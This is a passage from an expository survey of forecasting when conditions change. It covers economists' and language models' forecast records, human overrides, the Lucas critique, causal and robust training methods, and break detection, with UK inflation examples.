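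The forecasters usually lowered their forecasts before a recession, but by too little. In October of the year before, they still overestimated growth by 4.8 percentage points on average, and the International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical. Reluctance to announce bad news would not explain why they also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information, or that their models can't produce large swings away from normal growth. Most economists combine models with judgement, so the record can't be blamed on judgement alone, but having experienced people in charge of the models did not prevent these errors.

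Investment banks and political-risk firms publish outlooks each December that rely more on narrative. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 of these from fifteen institutions, and a second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three explained how it would affect a portfolio. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she has a commercial interest in the result. The 16% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Choosing the decisive event afterwards makes the task look easier than it was, while an outlook that lists ten risks gets ten chances to name it. Her complaint that the outlooks attach no probabilities or deadlines is more damaging, because forecasts without them can't be proved wrong and so teach people little.

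### Language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast a series or event it wasn't trained on. It reads the question, searches for news and statistics, and returns a probability. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores are averaged across forecasts, and a lower average is better.

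ForecastBench compares these systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, meaning that the test did not detect a difference, though one may still exist.

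The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures the models against a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The institute lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

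Half of the benchmark's score comes from questions on prediction platforms, for which the forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, so a good score is weak evidence that it would notice a change the market had missed.

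Live tournaments avoid the problem of an old human baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of its top human forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though one lead was not statistically significant. The humans won again between January and April 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

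The cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions ran for at most four months. For an institution facing a sudden change, speed and cost may matter as much as rank. According to the same article, a forecast from a team of superforecasters takes a week and costs more than $10,000, while one company's automated forecast takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. An agency could request an automated forecast every morning during a crisis.

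### Tests on surprises

Forecasters can have a good average on several hundred questions and still fail under a regime change. Most questions in any given quarter have ordinary answers, and a regime change can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction at once. Progress in AI may be an example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and machine forecasters have underestimated it every year. They usually take a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly if the rate is changing. Some experts reply that the misses amount to one large correlated error and that the method is sound, but a few years of data on a single field aren't enough to tell whether they are right.

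Researchers can also test a language model on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Karkar and Chopra (2025) did this in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* and found that accuracy varied greatly by subject. Giving the models recent news improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. An event after the cutoff is new to the model but may still follow the usual pattern, as when the favourite wins an election.

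*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) comes closest to isolating a regime change. It tests language models on series in which growth speeds up and may then suddenly break, and finds that more capable models forecast worse. They raise the upper end of their predicted range to follow the accelerating growth but barely move the lower end. In a simulated epidemic, this happened when accelerating growth broke, but not when steady growth ended in the same crash. The pattern also appeared in measles data that the researchers had not selected for containing breaks. It resembles the error of the Covid forecasting teams, who most often predicted a rise for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

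Language models can also be too cautious. In the share-price tests of *LEAF* (2026), leading models systematically avoided predicting the most extreme rises and falls, much as economists missed both recessions and booms. So an institution can't correct these errors by always widening or always narrowing the forecasts.

None of this shows that people would do better than language models when the regime changes. *Is Capability a Liability?* finds a difference between stronger and weaker models. The ForecastBench comparison groups questions by source, and the Metaculus Cup ranks entrants on all its questions together. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only some of the benchmark's market questions concern novel or fast-changing situations. To find out who copes better, a contest would have to give people and language models the same questions and report separate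 scores for regime changes, which neither of these contests does.

### Combining a model with human judgement

An institution doesn't have to choose one forecaster. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) separates two questions about adding a language model to an existing forecast: whether the new forecast should replace the old one, and whether it improves a combination of the two. The same distinction applies to adding a person. Let g be the model's forecast, f the person's, y the outcome and w the weight on the person. The combined forecast is g + w(f − g), and its average squared error is

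E[(g − y)²] − 2w E[(y − g)(f − g)] + w² E[(f − g)²]

The first term is the model's own error. When w is small, the third term is negligible, so giving the person a little weight helps whenever E[(y − g)(f − g)] is positive. That happens if the person's prediction tends to differ from the model's in the direction of the actual outcome. The person need not be more accurate than the model. A full override sets w to 1, and on average it helps only if the person is more accurate than the model in the cases they override.

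Suppose that in a recession the lender's model still predicts a 5% default rate for high earners, the true rate is 10%, and a pessimistic loan officer predicts 20%. The officer's error is twice the model's, but averaging the two predictions with a weight of one third on the officer's gives exactly 10%, so the lender correctly stops approving these loans under its 8% limit. If the officer predicts 20% every year, though, the same weight also gives 10% in normal years, and the lender turns away good borrowers.

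If one year in ten is a recession, the fixed weight with the lowest average squared error is one thirtieth, which gives a forecast of 5.5% every year. That is too low to change any decision, even in a recession. The officer's judgement is valuable only if the officer disagrees more when a recession is coming, and economists' record suggests that few people can do this early.

Human input has a better record when it supplies information the model lacks. *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts* describes a survey that asked ordinary people how well the public was following Covid precautions. Adding the answers to a computational model improved its forecasts of American cases one to three weeks ahead. Very few models in the Forecast Hub allowed behaviour to change during the forecast period, so the crowd supplied information about a variable that most models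 held fixed, and did not have to judge whether the model's forecast was wrong.

People can also override a forecast by withdrawing it without replacing it. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records that the CDC stopped publishing Covid case forecasts on 22 December 2021 because of their low reliability. The poor performance of the last published ranges supports that decision, but the CDC made it after the forecasts had failed in several waves. Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts much more quickly, but the alert counts don't show whether patients did better or worse without them.

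There is little direct evidence on how well people override models when conditions change, partly because of selective labels. For example, a lender sees the result when an officer approves someone the model would reject, but not when the officer rejects someone the model would approve. To learn whether those rejections help, the lender has to record both judgements at the time and approve a random share of the rejected applicants anyway.

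## Whether causal structure or robust training protects a model

Analysts can try to build a model on relationships that will hold when conditions change, rather than rely on people to notice that the model has failed. Economists have argued about how to do this since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have since developed methods with the same aim. The economists began with the case in which an institution itself changes conditions by adopting a new policy.

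### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to compare policies. They estimated a model's parameters from past data, entered a hypothetical path for taxes or the money supply, and calculated what would follow. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such calculations give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well the model fits the past. The parameters summarise the decisions of households and firms. Those decisions depend on expectations, which depend on policy, so a new policy changes the parameters used to evaluate it.

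One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, the firm can't tell whether demand has shifted towards its product, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising. It assumes both are partly true, so unexpected inflation leads firms to produce more. Inflation they expected doesn't change their output.

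Lucas wrote the model in terms of output. A version with unemployment and invented numbers, all in per cent, is

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data will find that unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation, and the line will forecast well as long as the old policy lasts. The line implies that a government needs 6% inflation to get 3% unemployment.

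| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, average year | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| New policy, once people expect it | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| A further surprise | 10% | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The policy works until people expect it. Inflation is then three times what it was, unemployment is back where it started, and the government can return unemployment to 3% only by surprising everyone again.

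The slope of the line can change too. In the model it is proportional to θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices relative to the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around its expected value. If the two variances are equal, θ is ½. If an erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to ¼ and a surprise of a given size has half its former effect, because firms attribute most price rises to inflation.

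Economists had used simulations to test whether permanently higher inflation would lower unemployment, and most of the major models implied that it would. Lucas showed how a model could give this answer even if it were false. Suppose each year's inflation tends to be a fraction ρ of the previous year's. A regression of output on this year's and last year's inflation will then give coefficients of θβ and −θβρ, where β measures how readily firms shift production between periods. Their sum, θβ(1 − ρ), looks like the permanent effect of an extra point of inflation. If ρ is 0.6, 40% of the first-year effect appears permanent, although the true permanent effect is zero.

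Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, which he attributed to how forecasters used them. They re-estimated the equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and adjusted the intercept after a run of errors in one direction. These habits keep a model close to a slowly changing economy, but they give no information about how people would behave under a different policy. A good forecasting record is therefore not evidence that a model can compare policies.

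The standard method can also underestimate a policy's effect. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as though firms expected it to be permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy equipment now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average, and then lasts for one, would raise firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

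The same problem affects any model fitted under one policy and used to choose another. The lender's high earners default 5% of the time under the current interest rate and the current rules for pursuing debts. If the lender announced that it would stop pursuing small debts, the 5% figure would be a poor guide to their default rate afterwards.

A fitted relation can also fail when nobody's expectations change. Suppose a hospital sends everyone with a certain lung disease straight to intensive care, and few of them die. A model fitted to those records will rate such patients as low-risk. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who can do without intensive care, it will withhold from new patients the treatment that kept earlier ones alive.

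### Parameters that policy does not change

Lucas's remedy was to model how the parameters depend on policy. Write λ for the rule the government follows, x for the policy variables and y for the state of the economy. Then

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), e_t)

where e is a random shock and θ now stands for all the parameters that describe people's behaviour. The economist has to estimate the function θ(λ) instead of a single fixed θ. In the Phillips curve example, this means estimating β, which depends on such things as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. The economist can then work out expected inflation and the slope of the curve for each policy under consideration. Economists call parameters like β "deep", because they describe tastes and technology and not the response to one particular policy.

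An early application, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, took two existing models of the American economy, let the expectations in them respond to the policy rule, and then simulated different constant rates of money growth.

The remedy works only for policies that people understand. If a government changes course without announcing any pattern, people find out gradually, and Lucas saw no way to predict their behaviour in the meantime. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond have to tell them the policy.

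A more basic objection is that deep parameters may shift too. Lucas assumed that β would be reasonably stable over time and across economies at a similar level of development, though he accepted in a footnote that technological change shifts the parameters of production. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a demonstration by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the remedy is itself open to the Lucas critique. For example, people with sensible expectations will allow for the chance that the government changes its rule, and their behaviour under the old rule will already reflect that chance. An economist who assumes nobody had considered the change will therefore misread the old data.

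So whether a parameter is deep depends on what changes. β is probably safer than the fitted Phillips curve for predicting the effects of a new monetary policy, but it may be no safer after a war or a new technology. Central banks use structural models built on Lucas's principle, and those models also failed to predict the inflation of the early 2020s.

### Causal predictors, invariance and worst-case training

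Machine-learning researchers rarely have a theory of behaviour to start from. Their simplest method is to give the model only features that cause the outcome. If income and debts determine whether a person defaults, the fitted relation between these features and default still holds under covariate shift. A relation fitted to a feature that is only correlated with default may not hold.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use artificial data to show when this helps. A simple version of their equation is

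y = x + s·r + e

where x causes the outcome y, r is a feature associated with it for other reasons, and e is noise. All three vary independently with a variance of 1. The number s gives the strength and direction of r's association with y, and it equals 1 in the training data. A model fitted to both features learns to predict x + r, and a model restricted to the cause predicts x. In a new setting, their average squared errors are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s².

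| Association of r in the new setting, s | Error using both features | Error using only the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no association) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causal model does better only if the other feature has lost more than half its association with the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues tested the two extreme cases, s = 1 and s = −1, and found the same pattern.

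The theoretical guarantee for causal predictors is that no other model has a smaller maximum error when the features can change by arbitrarily large amounts. As Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, it assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and that the new setting changes the features but not how those causes produce the outcome. When the changes are mild, a model that also uses other features may be much more accurate.

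Analysts often don't know which features are causes. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead looks for relations that are stable across environments. The analyst divides the past data into these environments, such as years or regions. The algorithm learns a representation φ, which combines or discards features, and a rule w that predicts from φ. It minimises the total error over all environments, subject to the condition that no other rule applied to φ would do better than w in any environment.

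*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* uses the standard example of a model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Suppose 90% of the cows in one collection of photographs stand on grass, but only 60% in another. The best weight to put on grass differs between the collections, so the condition pushes the algorithm to ignore grass. The animal's shape is equally informative in both, so the algorithm still uses it.

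The method can go wrong if there are too few environments. Suppose neither applying by phone nor applying at a weekend causes default. In one region the correlations of these two features with default are 0.3 and 0.1, and in another they are 0.1 and 0.3. Each correlation differs between the regions, but the sum of the two features predicts default equally well in both, so the algorithm may treat the sum as a stable predictor. A third region where both correlations were 0.3 would expose the mistake.

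Nastl and Hardt note that Rosenfeld and co-authors (2021) identified major failure cases of invariant risk minimisation, and that several modified versions followed. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) adds an example in which the method's success depends on how the environments differ. In artificial data, the method identified a misleading feature perfectly when the feature's strength across environments was 1, −1 and 0, but became unreliable when the strengths were −1, 1 and 1. In this setting the method's penalty responds to differences in the square of the strength, and all the squares in the second case are 1. A rival method succeeded in the second case but did no better than chance in the first, so an institution would need to know how its environments differ before choosing between the two methods.

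Worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't look for a stable relation. The analyst specifies a set 𝓗 of possible future distributions, and the algorithm chooses the parameters θ that give the lowest error under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: max over H in 𝓗 of E_H[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first changes the training cases, within the permitted set, to make the current model's errors as large as possible. It then adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the original and changed cases together.

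The choice of set largely determines the result. If one past year in ten was a recession, ordinary fitting predicts a 5.5% default rate for the lender's high earners. If the set contains both normal years and recessions, worst-case training predicts 10%, the recession rate, because squared error is larger in recessions and predicting 10% minimises it there. The lender would then refuse high earners every year under its 8% limit, even though their loans are good in nine years out of ten. If the analyst adds a depression with 20% defaults to the set, the prediction rises to 20%. *Robust Predictive Modeling* compares the loss from this caution to an insurance premium, and adds that a shift beyond the range inferred from the training data can still degrade the model.

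### What the tests found

Nastl and Hardt tested causal predictors on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from Gardner and colleagues' collection. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to judge which features cause the outcome. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causes. They put obesity on a longer list of "arguably causal" features because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They left high blood pressure off both lists because they regarded it as a consequence of diabetes. They trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features and tested them on groups or places absent from the training data.

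Models that used all the features were the most accurate on every task, in both the old and the new settings, within the margin of error. They usually lost no more accuracy in the new settings than the causal models did, and on seven tasks they lost significantly less. The one exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model lost less only because it predicted the more common outcome for everybody. On the five tasks with features that were probably consequences of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting.

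The short lists of causes explain part of the result. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt accepted only five causes out of 7,491 features, and on seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. Models using the longer lists of arguable causes did better, and on 15 tasks they lost about as much accuracy between settings as models using all the features. Discarding most of the features probably lowered accuracy, and nothing in these tasks appears to have made up for the loss.

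Machlanski and colleagues reply that the tests did not meet the conditions under which causal predictors should perform better. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled as causes changed the most in their relation to the outcome, while many other features hardly changed. In predicting income, the unstable "causes" included race and place of birth. Either the labels were wrong or some unrecorded factor affected both the feature and income.

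The reply explains the result but doesn't overturn it, and Nastl and Hardt say that the theory is sound but its assumptions are unrealistic for such data. An institution can't tell from an expert's list of causes which relations have stayed stable, because checking this still requires outcomes from the new setting.

In *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference talk, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues propose that the extra features help because a hidden factor, whose distribution shifts, influences both the recorded features and the outcome. Suppose high earners with secure jobs default at 2.5% and those with insecure jobs at 15%, but the lender doesn't record job security. If 20% have insecure jobs, the group defaults at 5%. If a recession raises that share to 60%, the group defaults at 10%, but a model trained before the recession on income alone still predicts 5%. Now suppose people with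 insecure jobs run up overdrafts. Overdrafts may not cause default, but a model that includes them will see more of them in the recession and raise its predictions. Including overdrafts turns some of the concept shift into covariate shift, which the model can handle.

In Reddy and colleagues' comparison, gradient boosting, a standard method, was right for 69.9% of cases in new settings when it used only causal features and 77.0% when it used all features. Invariant risk minimisation was right for 61.2% and 64.9%, so it was less accurate with all features than gradient boosting was with only causal features.

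Most other comparisons have also found no consistent advantage for special training over ordinary fitting. Nastl and Hardt report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran extensive experiments on image datasets and found that no method for generalising to new settings systematically beat ordinary fitting. Gardner and colleagues found much the same with tabular data. Nastl and Hardt could test invariant risk minimisation and similar causal methods on eight tasks, and none of these methods improved on standard models fitted to the arguable causes.

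*Robust Predictive Modeling* reports better results on two tasks. The first is predicting which of the online retailer's customers will leave after the "buy one, get two free" promotion. The second uses about 8,000 intensive-care records, with models fitted to data from three American regions and tested on the fourth. The figures measure how well each model ranks cases by risk, on the scale where guessing gives 50.

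| Training method | Retail customers after the promotion | Patients in a new region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting | 65.9 | 85.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.2 | 88.1 |
| Worst case among past groups | 67.0 | 86.8 |
| Worst case with both kinds of shift in the set | 68.9 | 91.4 |

The last method is the paper's own and the comparison covers only two tasks, so the method's advantage needs independent confirmation. The contrast between the columns is still plausible. The paper suggests that the hospital regions differ mainly in their mix of patients, while the promotion reversed the relation between discounts and customer loyalty. The retailer had never offered a discount above 20% before, so its earlier data probably could not have revealed that reversal, however it was divided.

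Causal restrictions sometimes improve predictions when conditions change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a causally constrained model was less accurate than an unconstrained one in the old setting but more accurate after the correlations among the features changed. Nastl and Hardt mention research suggesting that causal methods help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where patients don't receive the care reflected in hospital records.

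A more recent theoretical paper, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), examines whether causal knowledge helps once a few outcomes from the new setting are available. Its example is predicting skin cancer in a population with different skin tones. The doctors know two causes of the disease and know that one symptom looks different on different skin, but they are unsure about a second symptom. They can use plentiful old data to fit one model to the causes alone and another to the causes plus the second symptom, then choose between the models using outcomes from a small number of new patients.

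The number of new patients they need depends on Δ, the difference between the two models' errors in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, a careful procedure needs roughly in proportion to 1/Δ patients, and no procedure can reliably succeed with fewer. Simply comparing the models on the new patients may require a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ would quadruple the number of patients instead of doubling it. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between models, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift, which agrees with the artificial example above.

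### Predicting a case and predicting the effect of an action

All these tests measure how well a model predicts outcomes in a new setting, not whether it can predict the effects of an action. A model with every available feature can predict outcomes very well and still be useless for predicting what an action will do. For example, high blood pressure helps to identify people with diabetes because diabetes raises the risk of it. If a clinic treats a patient's blood pressure and enters the new reading, the model's predicted probability of diabetes may fall, but the patient is no less likely to have the disease.

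To predict the effect of an action, an analyst has to follow the causal links. In the procedure that *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes, the analyst changes the variable that the action sets, then calculates the effect on each variable that depends on it, in turn, up to the outcome. A lender that raises its interest rate would first calculate the new instalments, then the money the borrower has left each month, and then the chance of default. The borrower's age and past income stay the same. If the lender only wants to predict default and already has all these figures, following the whole chain is a mistake, because errors accumulate at each link.

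Good predictive models are still useful for estimating treatment effects from past records. To compare treated and untreated patients fairly, analysts predict each patient's chance of receiving the treatment and the outcome expected for similar patients. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) found in simulations that a foundation model for tabular data had practical advantages over conventional methods for these intermediate predictions. But better predictions can't show whether the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Judging that requires knowing how doctors chose whom to treat.

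An effect measured in one place also does not always hold in another. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did so much less in California. A school district could forecast next year's test results from every feature it records, but before paying for smaller classes, it would need evidence of their effect on its own pupils or a good reason to think its schools resemble Tennessee's more than California's.

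## Detecting a change and updating the model

Causal restrictions and robust training only partly protect a model against changing conditions, so an institution also has to detect changes and update the model. Coroneo's *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) states that recognising structural changes as they occur is crucial to accurate forecasting but difficult. One large error may be noise, but if conditions have changed, an institution that waits for more errors keeps acting on bad forecasts.

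### Testing for a break

When analysts know the date of a possible break, such as the day a new bankruptcy law took effect, they can use a test that the econometrician Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. They fit the model to all the data, then separately to the data from before and after the date. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as a single one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Let S be the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ the sums from the separate fits, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of observations, and k the number of parameters. Then

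F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

Suppose the model is just an average, with 100 observations before the date, 5 after it, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the two averages differ by 2, F is about 19. Without a break, F would exceed 3.9 only 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence of one. If the averages differ by 0.3, F is about 0.4, which is no evidence of a break.

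The usual threshold for declaring a break is too low if the analyst chose the date by looking for the most suspicious point in the series, because with many candidate dates, one will probably look like a break by chance.

An institution that monitors a model month by month doesn't know when a change will come. It can keep a running total of the model's errors, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM. Each month it adds the latest error e, subtracts a small allowance a, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

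C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t − a)

The institution investigates when the total C passes a threshold. Random errors tend to cancel out, and the allowance pulls C back towards zero, but repeated errors in one direction add up. A second total with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too high.

The table gives average times for a pair of totals with an allowance of 0.5. Errors are in standard deviations and are assumed to be independent and normally distributed.

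| | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms | 168 months | 465 months |
| Delay after a jump of 0.3 | about 60 months | about 100 months |
| Delay after a jump of 1 | 8.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Delay after a jump of 2 | 3.3 months | 4.0 months |

For one model, the higher threshold seems better. It reduces false alarms from one every 14 years to one every 39, and the institution detects a jump of 1 only two months later than it would with the lower threshold. But an agency with 50 models would still have a false alarm about every nine months, compared with about every three months at the lower threshold. The right choice depends on how harmful an unnecessary review is compared with a few more months of bad decisions.

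### How much old data to keep

Once analysts suspect a break, they have to decide how much of the old data to use in the new estimate. Return to the series with 100 observations before the break and 5 after it, and suppose the aim is to estimate the new mean. The average of the last five observations is right on average, but noise gives it an expected squared error of 1/5, or 0.20. Averaging all 105 removes most of the noise but pulls the estimate towards the old mean. If the mean has jumped by δ, the expected squared error from pooling is

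(100/105)² δ² + 1/105

| Jump in the mean | All 105 observations | Last 5 only | Best weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

After a large change, the old data are nearly useless for estimating the new mean, but after a small one they are a better guide than five noisy new observations. Pooling the old and new data is as accurate as using the new data alone when δ² = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where δ is the size of the change and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new observations. Here, that gives δ = 0.46. This break-even size falls as new observations arrive. For a change of 0.3, using the new data alone becomes the better choice from the thirteenth new observation.

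The best mix gives the old average a weight of two thirds after a jump of 0.3 and about 5% after a jump of 2. Analysts can't calculate that weight exactly, because they don't know the size of the jump. Their estimate of the jump from five observations has a standard error of 0.46, which is larger than the jump of 0.3. A common compromise is to give observations less weight as they age.

A test for a break is also a poor way to decide which data to use. With five new observations, the Chow test at the 5% level has a 50% chance of detecting a jump of about 0.9. If the true jump is between 0.46 and 0.9, the test will probably miss it, even though pooling the old and new data is worse than using the new data alone.

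### Adding recent errors to the next forecast

A mean is a single parameter, but analysts can't refit a model with 50 parameters to five new observations. Forecasters therefore often keep the parameters fixed and adjust the forecast. One such adjustment, intercept correction, adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast.

In the first section's inflation series, each value is half the previous one plus a constant, and a one-point rise in that constant lifts the average from 2% to 4%. If inflation is now 4%, the old model predicts 3% for the next period, then 2.5%, then 2.25%, because its forecasts move back toward the old average of 2%. If the forecaster adds the recent error of one point to the constant, the forecast stays at 4%.

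In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*, Hendry and Muellbauer blame this tendency to return to an old average for a decade of errors in British productivity forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. Hendry and Muellbauer report that a version of such a model designed to adapt after shifts would have cut the typical error by 75% over the decade from 2010. This result is also retrospective, and they add that the adapted forecasts would have failed badly in 2020.

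A correction also carries the noise in the last error into the next forecast. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the series has shifted by δ, the expected squared error is 1 + δ² without a correction and 2 with a correction based on one error. The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Basing the correction on the average of five errors lowers the expected squared error from 2 to 1.2, but the forecaster has to wait five periods to collect them.

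Forecasters made such adjustments for decades before anyone explained well why they worked. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that critics called them "con adjustments". Hendry once criticised a forecaster at the US Federal Reserve for using them, asking why anyone would adjust a good model. He changed his mind after advising a parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991.

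### British inflation from 2021 to 2024

Castle, Doornik and Hendry apply a more elaborate form of the idea to British consumer prices. They fit a model of the monthly price level to data from January 2010 to March 2021, then forecast one month at a time. When an error is too large to be noise, they first treat it as a one-off by adding a variable that absorbs that month's error and leaves the trend unchanged. If the cause was a measurement mistake, the next forecast should be accurate. If the next error is also large and in the same direction, they test whether a new trend can replace the two one-off corrections.

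The new trend can be linear, adding the same amount every month, or log-linear, rising quickly and then flattening. It stays in use until the forecasts fail again.

| Large errors | New trend | Forecasts run to | Typical error in the price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | log-linear | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | linear | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | log-linear | September 2023 | 0.47% |

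The last set of forecasts extends 16 months ahead, past the point where annual inflation peaked at over 9% and through its first eight monthly falls. In October 2023, the researchers responded to another large error by adding a fourth trend, this time to capture slower price growth.

They also simulated 10,000 series in which growth changed after 80 periods, and tested each new error at the 1% level. When the change in growth was at least four times the standard deviation of the noise, the test detected it from the first error more than 90% of the time. Changes half as large took two periods to detect, because a series on a new trend is twice as far from the old trend after two periods as after one. Castle and colleagues say that four or five observations are enough to detect a break of almost any size, which seems too optimistic. If the change in growth is half the standard deviation of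 the noise, the fifth error will average only 2.5 standard deviations, and a 1% test will miss it slightly more often than not.

In a companion paper, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), the same economists argue that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's forecast failures but that slow reactions also mattered. They report that their method forecast substantially better than the Bank's projections. They don't claim that anyone could have foreseen the shocks, and their method also makes a large error after each one. They counted seven such errors in three years in an earlier version of the work, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (2025).

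The researchers had some benefit of hindsight. Each forecast uses only the price data that existed at the time, but they chose the method after seeing the episode, and they acknowledge in the 2025 version that it was not available before April 2022. They also judged from a graph that the second break had probably begun in August 2021, two months before the first large error it caused.

The choice between a linear and a log-linear trend matters even more. The log-linear trend they added in spring 2022 raised the predicted price level by about 5% by September 2023. A linear trend with the same early rise would have added more than three times as much. A test on two errors has to distinguish between these trends. For the break of October 2023, they assumed a log-linear trend after a single error, which can't distinguish between them at all. A forecaster in 2022 also had little reason to expect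 the new trend to last 16 months, since the starting model already contained ten shifts in eleven years.

Most of these objections don't apply to one small test. After finishing the companion paper, Castle and colleagues compared the fourth trend's forecasts with new price data up to August 2024. The typical error was 0.43%, and the forecasts were generally too low. Five months of data provide little evidence, and the 2025 version had predicted that this trend would certainly fail once inflation stabilised.

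There is good evidence that the errors of spring 2021 contained a warning that a forecaster could have used. There is much weaker evidence that a forecaster choosing a method in 2021 would have chosen this one, or would have kept the right trend in 2022. A convincing test would fix the rules in advance, apply them to many countries and quieter periods, and count false alarms as well as successes. INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* reports the researchers' modest proposal that the Bank add the approach to its existing suite of models.

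Kanngiesser and Willems, in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had been unbiased, so the errors in different periods roughly cancelled out. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast therefore could not have produced the same gain. A correction is useful only if it starts soon after a shift and stops when the shift has passed.

A trend also doesn't help in choosing an interest rate. The 16-month forecast used data from before most of the increases that took the Bank's rate to 5.25% by August 2023. It may have been accurate because higher rates had little effect in that time, or because they slowed price growth and happened to produce the predicted path. Castle and colleagues mention both possibilities in the 2025 version. The model doesn't include an interest rate, so it can't show which is correct.

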